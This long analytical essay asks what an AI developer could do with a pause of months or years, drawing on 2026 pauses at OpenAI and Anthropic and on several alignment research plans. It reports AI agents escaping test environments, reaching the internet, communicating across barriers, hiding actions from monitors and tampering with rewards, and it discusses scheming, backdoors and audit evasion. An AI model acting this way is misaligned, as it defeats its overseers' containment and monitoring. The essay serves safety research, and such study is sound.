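In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks that let a model score well by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test system, attack other companies' infrastructure and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment needed both a large model and the 80 environments. Anthropic had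 the environments because its monitors and reviewers had been catching such flaws during earlier work. Alder can't start experiments like this on the first day of a pause unless it has already collected the material.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A transfer also needs the approval of the company's leaders, who have to keep approving it once it requires sacrifices from them. The best-known promise of this kind dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", its word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

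OpenAI's promise of 20% was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the chips the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years (a hypothetical figure), the promised chips would be only 2% of the total by the end. The wording also didn't make clear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or a quarter of it each year.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told the press that it had never come close to getting 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Most of them spoke anonymously, so the exact shortfall is uncertain, but Leike's account is consistent with theirs.

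The superalignment team competed for resources with both products and capabilities research. A pause would remove only the competition from capabilities research, and competition from products can be stronger. Drawing on ten current and former employees, Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind its chatbot. The report was about long-term research in general, but safety research that doesn't improve the product would face the same pressure. If Alder's leaders wait until the pause begins to decide how to split resources, they will do so while Birch is catching up and customers are waiting.

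### OpenAI's August and September pauses

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, each time after its agents got past the limits of their environments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first stop. Right after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of executing code, then checked each piece of work before letting it restart.

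OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

OpenAI spent the time mostly on containment. It now requires stronger isolation for any program that executes code written by a model, and it redesigned its networks so that one break-in shouldn't give access to the internet. Its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors scan the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If staff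 can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, they must stop the activity.

OpenAI also spent some of the time on alignment, extending its alignment training to more stages of its most capable models' runs and working on scoring that better discourages unsafe behaviour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that the largest run was on hold while the company studied "various degrees of misalignment".

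The stop also interrupted safety research, which ran in the same clusters. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, but as of 18 August it had not yet moved a significant amount of work on Astra. So a company that pauses because its containment failed can lose some of the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. As evidence of progress, it reported a test modelled on the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is a good result, but the test covered a failure OpenAI already knew about and could give little evidence about the next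 one, which came within weeks, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

The second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, and lasted 11 days. This time OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI's description in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. These let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its networks, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

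This is a clear example of AI labour making a short pause more productive. An attempted escape either works or fails, so the agents got the reliable feedback they lacked when Kirgis and colleagues asked them to write research papers. But finding many flaws in 11 days doesn't show how many are left. OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

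Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision to restart training at the time. The company published its account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the day before OpenAI's account appeared, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses in its internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

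### Anthropic's freeze, transfer and pause

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. This was months before it paused any training, so the pause did not free the engineers, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the transfer and the pause together. Some researchers also left pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

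Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer, so the transfer lasted two or three months. It shows that a large company can quickly move many people to protective work if the tasks are well defined. But it's weak evidence about moving people into alignment research, because product engineers can close network connections and remove unneeded accounts without any training in alignment.

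Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to judge every one that the automated tools flagged. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, one group rebuilt the system while the owners of the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat, and required every repaired one to pass a new review before it returned to training.

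The experiment with the 80 flawed environments suggests that this month was well spent, since it showed how badly a model can turn out when such flaws aren't fixed. Anthropic says its spring effort made its released models less likely to seek reward in dangerous ways. But it admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and it suspects that missed flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models entered real computer systems without permission.

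After those incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In that time it built a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to adapt this system for training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it.

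Work resumed in stages. Outside evaluations restarted under new rules, such as checking that an environment is sealed before each test. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the detector. Human review was again the slowest step, and extra chips wouldn't have sped it up.

### A delay until January

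Anthropic has since started its longest announced delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models and use the time wisely. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay.

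The accompanying staff moves come closer to what the plans need than the April transfer did. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including senior technical leaders. They would otherwise be making the models more capable. Anthropic is also improving its training data and environments and has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

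The delay stops only one large run. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. He also says he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model's estimate that the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A company that keeps improving its methods during a delay can start the postponed run with better ones. The six weeks may still be valuable for protecting the weights, but they add much less than six weeks to the time available for alignment research before dangerous systems arrive.

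A smaller measure in the same announcement may achieve more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. In Lifland's model, keeping this rule throughout the period of automated research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but the comparison makes sense because the rule gives each new system's labour to safety first, when it is newest and strongest, whereas postponing a training run leaves all the existing AI labour free to work on capabilities.

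Outsiders have to take the company's word on both measures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company decides for itself what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the S-1 it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, and another commenter expected that someone would blow the whistle on a sham pause.

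Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. They disagree partly about what the extra time is for. Six weeks can be enough to secure a set of computers, but Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence.

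### From a few weeks to several months

Most of the work in these pauses had a clear end point, such as a patched flaw or a detector running in every environment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever that takes. This approach works well when engineers can tell whether they have met the standard. In a pause near human-level AI, the main task would be to establish that a system isn't scheming, which has no such clear end point. How quickly OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work is therefore a poor guide to how long Alder would need.

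Neither company has published how much computing power it moved to safety during its pauses or what that produced, so nobody can use their experience to estimate a, the largest part of the calculation. OpenAI's pauses seem to have left some chips idle, since many jobs were waiting for safer places to run.

They also give only weak evidence that a company would use up its lead. The nearest case is Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that the company held back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic only held back a release and kept developing its models. In a full pause near human level, Alder would lose both sales and progress, at the point when its AI researchers could be improving the next model fastest.

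The 2026 record is more useful as a guide to preparation. After the July break-in, OpenAI took more than five weeks to restart its largest run, and it spent much of that time on isolation and monitoring. If Alder entered its five-month pause with its containment in the same state, similar repairs could take up to a quarter of the pause. Anthropic did a good deal of comparable work between April and early summer without a general halt to training. Alder could do the same in the months before 1 January, while also preparing its experiments and reassigning some staff.

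## What a slowdown of a few months can be used for

Suppose Alder's containment, experiments and staff are ready when the pause begins on 1 January. Alder still has only five months. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap fills that time with work that uses existing methods and shows quickly whether a change has helped. Alder's researchers can alter the training, measure the result and try again without a theory of how AI systems acquire their aims.

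The researchers first make sure that a system's behaviour on tests is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which mainly means making scheming unlikely. They then build tests of the alignment and skills that a handoff needs. Finally, they improve the systems against those tests, which Greenblatt and Larsen think is close to ordinary machine learning if the first two steps succeed.

In practice the steps would overlap. Redwood Research would start improving systems against tests before anyone had ruled out scheming, because the systems may not be scheming, and even if they are, some results, especially on skills, may hold up. If the systems clearly were scheming, it would move effort from the tests to removing the scheming.

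### Making test results informative

More testing won't settle whether a system schemes. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a safety case shouldn't rely on searching for situations that provoke a model into revealing hidden aims, though such searches might help researchers study models they have made to scheme.

The roadmap offers two other ways to deal with scheming. One is to use methods that researchers have good reason to trust before seeing any results. For example, Alder could change how much a model knows about its own situation during training, or keep the model reasoning in readable text so that a monitor can follow it. The other is to study scheming in models that resemble the one researchers fear is scheming, and hope that the remedies also work on that model.

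Tests can mislead even if no system is scheming. A system may behave differently in a test just because the test is easy to recognize as one. Systems that keep learning on the job may drift from the version Alder tested, and bad behavior could spread among thousands of copies working together. Outsiders could also plant a hidden loyalty in a system by tampering with its training data. Greenblatt and Larsen's possible responses to such tampering range from security that keeps out even highly motivated attackers to hoping that nobody tries. Later systems might also lose a planted loyalty without anyone trying to remove it, since training a new model on an older one's outputs seems to remove many such backdoors.

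### Learning from models made to misbehave

Researchers can copy a model into an isolated cluster and change the copy's training so that it is more likely to scheme. Once they have confirmed that it does, they can apply a possible remedy and check whether the scheming has gone or the model has only become better at hiding it. They can score the remedy because they know what they put into the copy, whereas nobody knows whether Alder's main system is scheming. Being able to score remedies makes this work suitable for a short pause and for AI agents.

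The weak point is that a remedy may work only because of how the researchers made the example. For example, if they teach a model to sabotage code whenever it sees a certain phrase, a little ordinary training might remove the habit because it was never connected to the model's other goals. The same training might fail on a system that had come to scheme during months of normal training and understood what its developers were looking for.

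Testing remedies on varied examples partly solves this, because a remedy that works on many dissimilar examples is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Greenblatt thinks studying models that share only one feature with schemers could be more useful than teaching models to act like schemers, partly because researchers could produce huge numbers of varied cases. But if every example lacks something that real schemers have, more examples won't help.

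Greenblatt and Larsen's main hope for avoiding scheming is still this kind of trial and error. They think it is likely to be feasible, but trickier and less well understood than testing containment, which only requires estimating a system's capabilities, not its goals. Building good examples could be most of the work, which is another reason to start before the pause.

Catching the main system scheming would give researchers the most realistic case to study. They might be tempted to simply train the system not to repeat the behaviour, but that could waste the case, because the training may teach the system to avoid being caught. The roadmap advises keeping the system from learning that it has been caught, if possible. Training against the behaviour makes more sense if Alder has many different ways of detecting scheming, or is so rushed that it will use the system anyway.

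### Testing work that people cannot check

After a handoff, the systems will have to do research that nobody can check, so the tests need tasks that are hard for the system but have answers that people can find out. The roadmap suggests several:

- Alder asks a system to rediscover results that a research group has not published.
- It removes an idea from a model's knowledge and sees whether the model can find it again.
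- It gives a model only what people knew in 2005 and judges its strategic proposals with hindsight.
- It has systems design rockets without test flights, then builds the rockets to see if they fly.

These tasks test reasoning without feedback. They don't show what goals a system has, since a system could design an excellent rocket and still ignore instructions and resist correction. Greenblatt and Larsen go into much less detail about testing alignment. Their best guess at the aim of alignment is a system that generally follows instructions from the proper human authority and doesn't resist correction or oversight.

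The tests are also much smaller than the real job. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months after the handoff, some on tasks that are too dangerous to rehearse, such as building smarter successors. Testing is the step in the programme least suited to a short pause. Redwood expects it to be "a huge mess" if a developer has to do it all in a few months, because it depends on human labour and judgement that AI can't easily replace yet. A few years would make it much easier.

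### Improving the systems without fooling the tests

Once Alder has tests, it can train on some and hold others back. The held-back tests should come from subjects the training didn't cover, because Chen and colleagues found that gains on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Redwood Research suggests using rougher tests that take fewer resources for everyday work, and occasionally checking progress with more accurate tests that take more.

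Developers already have a commercial reason to make systems follow instructions on short tasks that customers can check. Redwood Research expects them to succeed at that without a slowdown. Alder should therefore use its pause to work on long tasks whose results are hard to judge, where customers would be slower to notice a fault.

The systems also have to become better at safety research. They may do it badly because they are sabotaging it, because they have learned to produce work that people like, or because they lack the ability. The roadmap proposes training them on difficult conceptual problems in fields such as physics and mathematics, in the hope that the skill carries over. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that this is capabilities research and could speed up the race. They consider it because systems with the right skills might be ready for a handoff at a lower level of general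 ability.

In one of the roadmap's estimates, the safety speed-up is the capabilities speed-up raised to the power 0.6. If AI made capabilities research 30 times faster, a value inside Larsen's wide range for human-level systems, safety research would go 7.7 times faster and Alder's five months would yield about 38 research-months. Suppose Alder spent January only on making its systems better at safety work, and raised the exponent to 0.7 (an invented improvement). The speed-up would be 10.8, and the remaining four months would yield about 43 research-months, slightly more than the original 38. According to the roadmap, safety is likely to lag further behind at this level than the 0.6 rule implies, so all these figures are probably too high.

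### Two other short plans

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) assumes a harsher constraint, a company that will accept at most three months of delay. Hobbhahn works at the safety organisation Apollo Research but gives a personal opinion. He sets two minimum goals. The company must protect its model weights well enough that neither a thief nor the model itself can copy them out, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully.

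Hobbhahn puts readable reasoning first. Current models write out much of their thinking before they answer, and he would accept costs up to twice as high for normal uses, and five times as high for high-stakes ones, to keep that text understandable and true to the model's actual reasons so that monitors can read it. If developers lose readable reasoning, he would rely mainly on containment that assumes the model is scheming. His first layer of measures also includes better tests, a deeper understanding of scheming, and strong security.

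His second layer includes improvements to everyday alignment training, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and better ways to supervise strong systems. This research should continue, but he thinks waiting for the fundamentals is too risky when time is short. He also suggests that people might do better to write 100 project proposals for future AI researchers than to run experiments themselves, though he hasn't worked this idea through.

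The biggest difference from the roadmap is that Hobbhahn's plan relies on readable reasoning. In Greenblatt and Larsen's typical scenario, models think in a form people can't read, though they consider readable reasoning the most promising fallback if trial and error fails. Hobbhahn's plan therefore depends on decisions that developers make well before the pause. He admits an inconsistency, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make the sacrifices that readable reasoning requires. Some security measures may also take years to develop.

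One reader objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely be catastrophic, arguing that readable reasoning and a monitor would very likely be enough to stop the first such system from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded that he meant the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept, a weaker claim. If the reader is right, a company with only weeks might do best to concentrate on those two measures.

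Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a cycle in which the developer trains a model, audits it in several different ways, looks for the cause of any warning sign, then goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. No single audit is reliable, but Anthropic expects that no model of roughly human level could evade half a dozen good ones at once. The plan largely gives up on strong theoretical arguments for safety because Anthropic doubts that the theory will be ready in time.

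A simple calculation shows when a passed audit should reassure Alder. Let p be the chance that a training attempt produces a schemer, and m the chance that the audits miss it. Assume that the audits never raise a false alarm and that each attempt is independent of the last. The chance that the first model to pass is a schemer is then

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

| Chance that an attempt produces a schemer (p) | Audits miss 10% of schemers | Audits miss 30% of schemers |
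|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 90% | 47% | 73% |

Audits that would be reassuring if scheming were rare would be little better than a coin toss if scheming were the normal result of training.

If one round of retraining and auditing takes a month, Alder gets five attempts. At p = 90% and m = 10%, the chance that none passes is about one in three. A sixth month would allow another attempt, but repeated failures suggest that p is high, so Alder would have less reason to trust a model that finally passed. Anthropic adds that each repair selects for models that the audits can't catch, which raises m. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent, varied audits might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three audits could fail within a handful of rounds.

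Anthropic proposes to measure m by having researchers build misaligned models designed to slip past every audit. If they succeed, the audits need work. Failure would be weaker evidence that the audits are good enough, because real misalignment might take a form nobody thought of. When Anthropic wrote the plan, it knew of essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly would have missed. Its automated tests later failed to detect a misaligned unfinished model, which weakens that claim, although those tests are only some of the audits the plan calls for.

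### Using time to gain more time

Alder could also use part of its pause to make the pause longer. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this a priority in every phase before the handoff. AI systems could produce demonstrations that persuade governments of the danger, or help build tools that would let rivals trust an agreement. For example, they could design tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, search for hidden datacentres, or inspect a rival's secret work and report only whether the rival had kept the rules.

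Much verification work suits AI labour because one team can design a device and another can try to defeat it, which gives Alder a clear result even if it doesn't fully trust the designers. Military research could also extend a lead, but a misaligned system might take over the weapons it had helped build.

Suppose Alder spends a fifth of its resources throughout the five-month pause on seeking an agreement that would add another twelve months. That effort uses the equivalent of one month of the pause. If the added months are worth as much as the one given up, the effort breaks even at a one in twelve chance of success. If they are worth half as much, it needs a one in six chance. These figures are invented, but they show why an agreement could justify some effort even if it is unlikely.

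Five months may be too short to get the benefit. In *AI 2040*, inspectors need a year to locate the world's chips, and Alder must stay ahead of Birch while governments negotiate. So the tools and contacts have to be ready before the pause. Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments won't do much, and one reader wanted a companion plan for involving them. It would include briefing senior officials, practising answers to their objections, and deciding in advance whether trailing companies should merge with a leader they could no longer catch.

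If Alder catches its own system scheming, that might be its best argument for more time. Rivals and foreign governments could suspect Alder staged the incident, so the roadmap advises keeping records that outsiders can check. But Greenblatt and Larsen find it very plausible that even good evidence wouldn't persuade a government to arrange a slowdown. They think Alder should prepare for having to keep using systems it has repeatedly caught misbehaving.

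### If the methods do not work

The roadmap describes three ways its methods could fail, and the value of an extra month depends on which one occurs. If trial and error works but is too slow, more time helps directly. If researchers can see that a method doesn't work at all, extra months help only if they have a different approach to try, such as keeping the systems' reasoning readable. If a method appears to work but doesn't, as with the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Alder has no reason to ask for an extra month and may not benefit from one.

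Greenblatt and Larsen think misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. They expect that a developer with so little time will sometimes proceed despite substantial risk because waiting looks worse, and without much confidence about how large the risk is.

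## Research that needs a slowdown of several years

Five months may be enough for Alder to find out whether its systems pass good tests, but a capable system that was scheming could pass them too. Several longer research programmes aim to give better grounds for trust, such as knowledge of what a system computes or a proof of what it will do. Kokotajlo, interviewed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, thinks a few months are probably too short to solve alignment. This is partly because developers are likely to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training runs with a different design. Four stops of six months each (invented figures) would add up to two years, more than any company's likely lead.

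Few of these programmes come with a timetable, and the durations that proponents do give are guesses.

### Working out what a model computes

Training sets the billions of numbers inside a neural network, and no person chooses them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what those numbers compute, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's logic from the finished software. In a slowdown, researchers would use it to look inside a system for aims that good behaviour on tests could hide.

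Researchers first split the model's internal activity into parts that each mean one thing, then trace how those parts combine to produce a behaviour, and finally change some of the parts to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. To rule out hidden aims, they would also have to show that the explanation leaves out nothing important for the specific model they plan to trust.

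Researchers haven't settled the first step, which is to divide a model into parts they can interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe the model's activity as a short list of "features" that are easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers had applied this method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It also reports that the features can change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, and that a single concept can split across several features. It is hard to certify that a model has no hidden aim if a second analysis of the same model gives a different list of features. The survey concludes that it isn't clear whether present methods are suitable or sufficient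 for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. It adds that the field has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, so a researcher can present the examples that fit and leave out the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists unresolved conceptual questions, such as how to divide a network into parts, what makes a mechanistic explanation good, and what deception and lying are. Anyone building a deception detector has to answer the last question, at least roughly, before deciding what the detector should respond to.

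Partial understanding of an AI system could still catch it scheming, because one suspicious feature is enough to start an investigation. Showing that a system isn't scheming requires understanding much more of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI labellers describe ten million features and get 99.9% right. That leaves 10,000 wrong descriptions, any of which could have missed a hidden aim.

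Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years, huge investment and the freedom to retrain and redesign systems would produce AI he calls "non-robustly virtuous". Such a system would be honest because it had learned something close to the human concept of honesty and used it to choose its actions. Probes of its internal activity would show no secret plotting, and textbooks would explain which parts of training had taught it the concept. Interpretability is only one of the tools he would use, and he doesn't claim that the system would stay virtuous in untested situations.

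AI labour should help a lot with describing features and tracing their connections, because thousands of agents can divide the work. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment did well on problems for which people had already built good benchmarks, and nobody has agreed on equivalent benchmarks for this work. The agents labelling features could also be scheming. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability, and they list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks.

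The meaning of a model's internal representations can shift during training, as *Unboxing the Black Box* notes, so researchers who study a model that is still being trained may have to redo their analysis. A full pause would avoid this by freezing Alder's systems, which would let researchers study a fixed model, at least until someone retrains it to remove a fault.

### Explanations that a computer can check

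The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, hopes to automate the whole process, so that a computer finds the explanation of a model's behaviour and uses it to predict what the model will do. ARC has described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should).

A good explanation of a model has to improve on running the model many times and counting the results. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, ARC is currently trying to develop a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, and that is certifiably at least as accurate as this kind of sampling.

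Measuring the rate of very rare disasters by random sampling takes an impractical number of runs. If Alder runs a system on n random inputs and sees no disaster, it can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disaster at least 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion runs. Suppose a disaster needs two independent conditions inside the network, each present for one input in 100,000 (invented figures). Both occur together once in ten billion inputs, so Alder would need about ten billion runs to see one case. If a method had identified the two conditions, Alder could estimate the rate of each from ten million runs, a thousandth as many, which would contain about a hundred examples of each condition, and then multiply the two rates.

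Alder needs this kind of help against a system that behaves well until it sees a rare signal. But the prediction holds only for the range of inputs that someone specified, and a handoff would put systems in situations nobody had thought to include. ARC also hopes that explanations will help people train a system to report what it believes rather than what it expects a person to think.

ARC's programme depends on a chain of results:

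1. Whenever a network shows a striking pattern of behaviour, an explanation short enough to check must exist. This is still a conjecture.
2. Researchers must find a way to search for such explanations in simple networks.
3. The search must work on networks that have learned something from data.
4. It must then work at the size of a frontier model, at an affordable cost.
5. Someone must turn the explanations into a way of detecting misalignment and correcting it.

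ARC is working on the early steps of this research. One of its researchers wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems of estimating the average of a product of random quantities. These problems are much simpler than analyzing a trained language model.

According to a more recent account of the agenda, the Matching Sampling Principle, an idea about when reasoning should do as well as sampling, gave ARC a set of concrete technical problems. Progress on them clarified the larger picture, which led to more progress. After about 15 months, the two most recent public descriptions of the agenda left out much of what had become central. That is quick for a theoretical programme, but it makes it hard to estimate how much work remains, since another idea could reorganise the agenda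 again.

In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" that attacks the core difficulties of alignment, and plans to spend the next six months mainly on it to see how far it can get. The six months are not an estimate of when the work will be finished.

AI agents could speed up part of the cycle by trying many methods, since there is a clear test of whether a method matches sampling on a given problem. It is harder to score the choice of a principle that leads to the right problems. Suppose half of a 15-month cycle is conceptual work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the other half 30 times faster. Each cycle would then take just under eight months, and ten more cycles would take about six and a half years instead of twelve and a half. All of these inputs are invented except the 15 months. Six and a half years fits Plan A but is at least twice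 as long as Plan B.

People disagree about whether the search in the second step can succeed. A reader of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a post by David Matolcsi, defends the idea by comparing it with ordinary training. Language models learn to replace a list of facts, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, with a theory. They do this even though a sceptic could have argued that they have too few parameters to store each fact separately and would never know when to make the replacement. A similar search might therefore learn which explanations are worth their length. The analogy makes success plausible, but ordinary training provides no certificate that the model found the right theory, and ARC wants to add one.

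### Proofs about what a system will do

A more demanding programme would give each important action a safety guarantee. David "Davidad" Dalrymple proposed the best-known version. People and AI systems would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system could then act only if it supplied a proof that, according to the model, its plan keeps the chance of those outcomes below a limit.

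The proof has to come last because it is meaningful only if the model and the rule are both right, and nobody can write the rule until the model has the terms to express it. Even short rules are hard to write. The supplement to *AI 2040* on governing space includes bans on slavery and torture, but says that advanced superintelligence might have to reflect for some time to determine their limits. One subproblem it lists is what counts as a negative experience.

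The programme is at an early stage. Looking back on Davidad's plan after two years, Charbel Raphael found no public attempt at the part that would make the system's values democratic. The complete lack of prototypes was Raphael's main reason for not recommending "safe by design" approaches to policymakers. Raphael also thought international coordination was an even bigger obstacle than expected. The plan might still "decay gracefully", because a project that gave up on formal proof could use ordinary software engineering to build AI systems piece by piece, in a form people can inspect.

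AI labour could greatly speed up the proving. A computer can check a formal proof without trusting whoever wrote it, so even a scheming system could do useful work. No computer can check in the same way whether the world model leaves something out or the rule forbids the right things. If getting the model and the rule right were a fifth of a programme that would take people ten years, AI working 30 times faster on the rest would cut the total to 2.3 years. If it were half, the total would be 5.2 years. A hostile system would also have a strong reason to offer sound proofs about a flawed model, so people would have to do the work on the model and the rule themselves or give it to systems they already trusted.

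Other theorists try to prove that a safety method works in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Developers have a finite amount of each, so they would also need to know how close they were to the limit.

### A theory of agents and their goals

A schemer is dangerous because of what it wants, but researchers don't agree on what it means for an AI system to want something. Agency theorists want to know when a system has a stable goal, whether that goal survives when the system becomes smarter or builds a successor, and what would make a system accept correction it could resist. With answers, researchers in the other programmes would know what to look for.

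Soares had this work in mind when he imagined pieces that each take 25 years of serial research. AI systems thinking 100 times faster than people could in principle cut each piece to three months.

How much the extra time helps depends in practice on whether people can recognise a good answer. A small example comes from comments on *AI 2040* about coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they had thought for much longer. One objection was that the person who emerges after a thousand years of thinking might seem alien, and that nobody today is obliged to adopt that person's wishes. A commenter therefore suggested that the AI should do what the future person would do if they were trying to help the present one, and only where many simulated futures agree. The commenter added that they might easily change their mind. This revision may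 well be an improvement, but no experiment shows that it is.

Millions of AI researchers could produce such proposals and objections very quickly, but people would still have to decide which to believe. Plan A's many years at human level would help, because people need calendar time to get used to new ideas. The theory doesn't need frontier systems or many chips, though, so researchers can do much of it before a slowdown begins.

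### Replacing today's training methods

All four programmes could contribute to a fifth, which is to replace systems that nobody designed in detail with ones that people can reason about. In the best case described by Astral Codex Ten, researchers replace today's AI with "more mathematical AI" and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. *ASI Safety*, teaching material from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, claims a consensus among safety researchers that aligning superintelligence needs its own solution and likely a new paradigm, even if aligning human-level AI does not. Opinion in the industry is more divided, and Kokotajlo describes people who expect to solve the problems as they go, without seriously slowing down.

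Kokotajlo's route starts with strict containment and a period of ordinary science, which produces the non-robustly virtuous systems described earlier. Those systems could then develop new mathematics and design AI that is transparent from the start, perhaps a hybrid that is only partly a neural network. Once people deeply trusted one generation, it would design the next. The order matters because an AI workforce secretly working against its employers can't be trusted to design its successors.

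He thinks a decade would probably be too short if only people did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion honest systems at the level of human researchers, thinking 100 times faster than people, would solve the problem in a few years. Adding the couple of years needed to get honest systems gives a total of roughly five years, about the length of the second pause in the *AI 2040* scenario.

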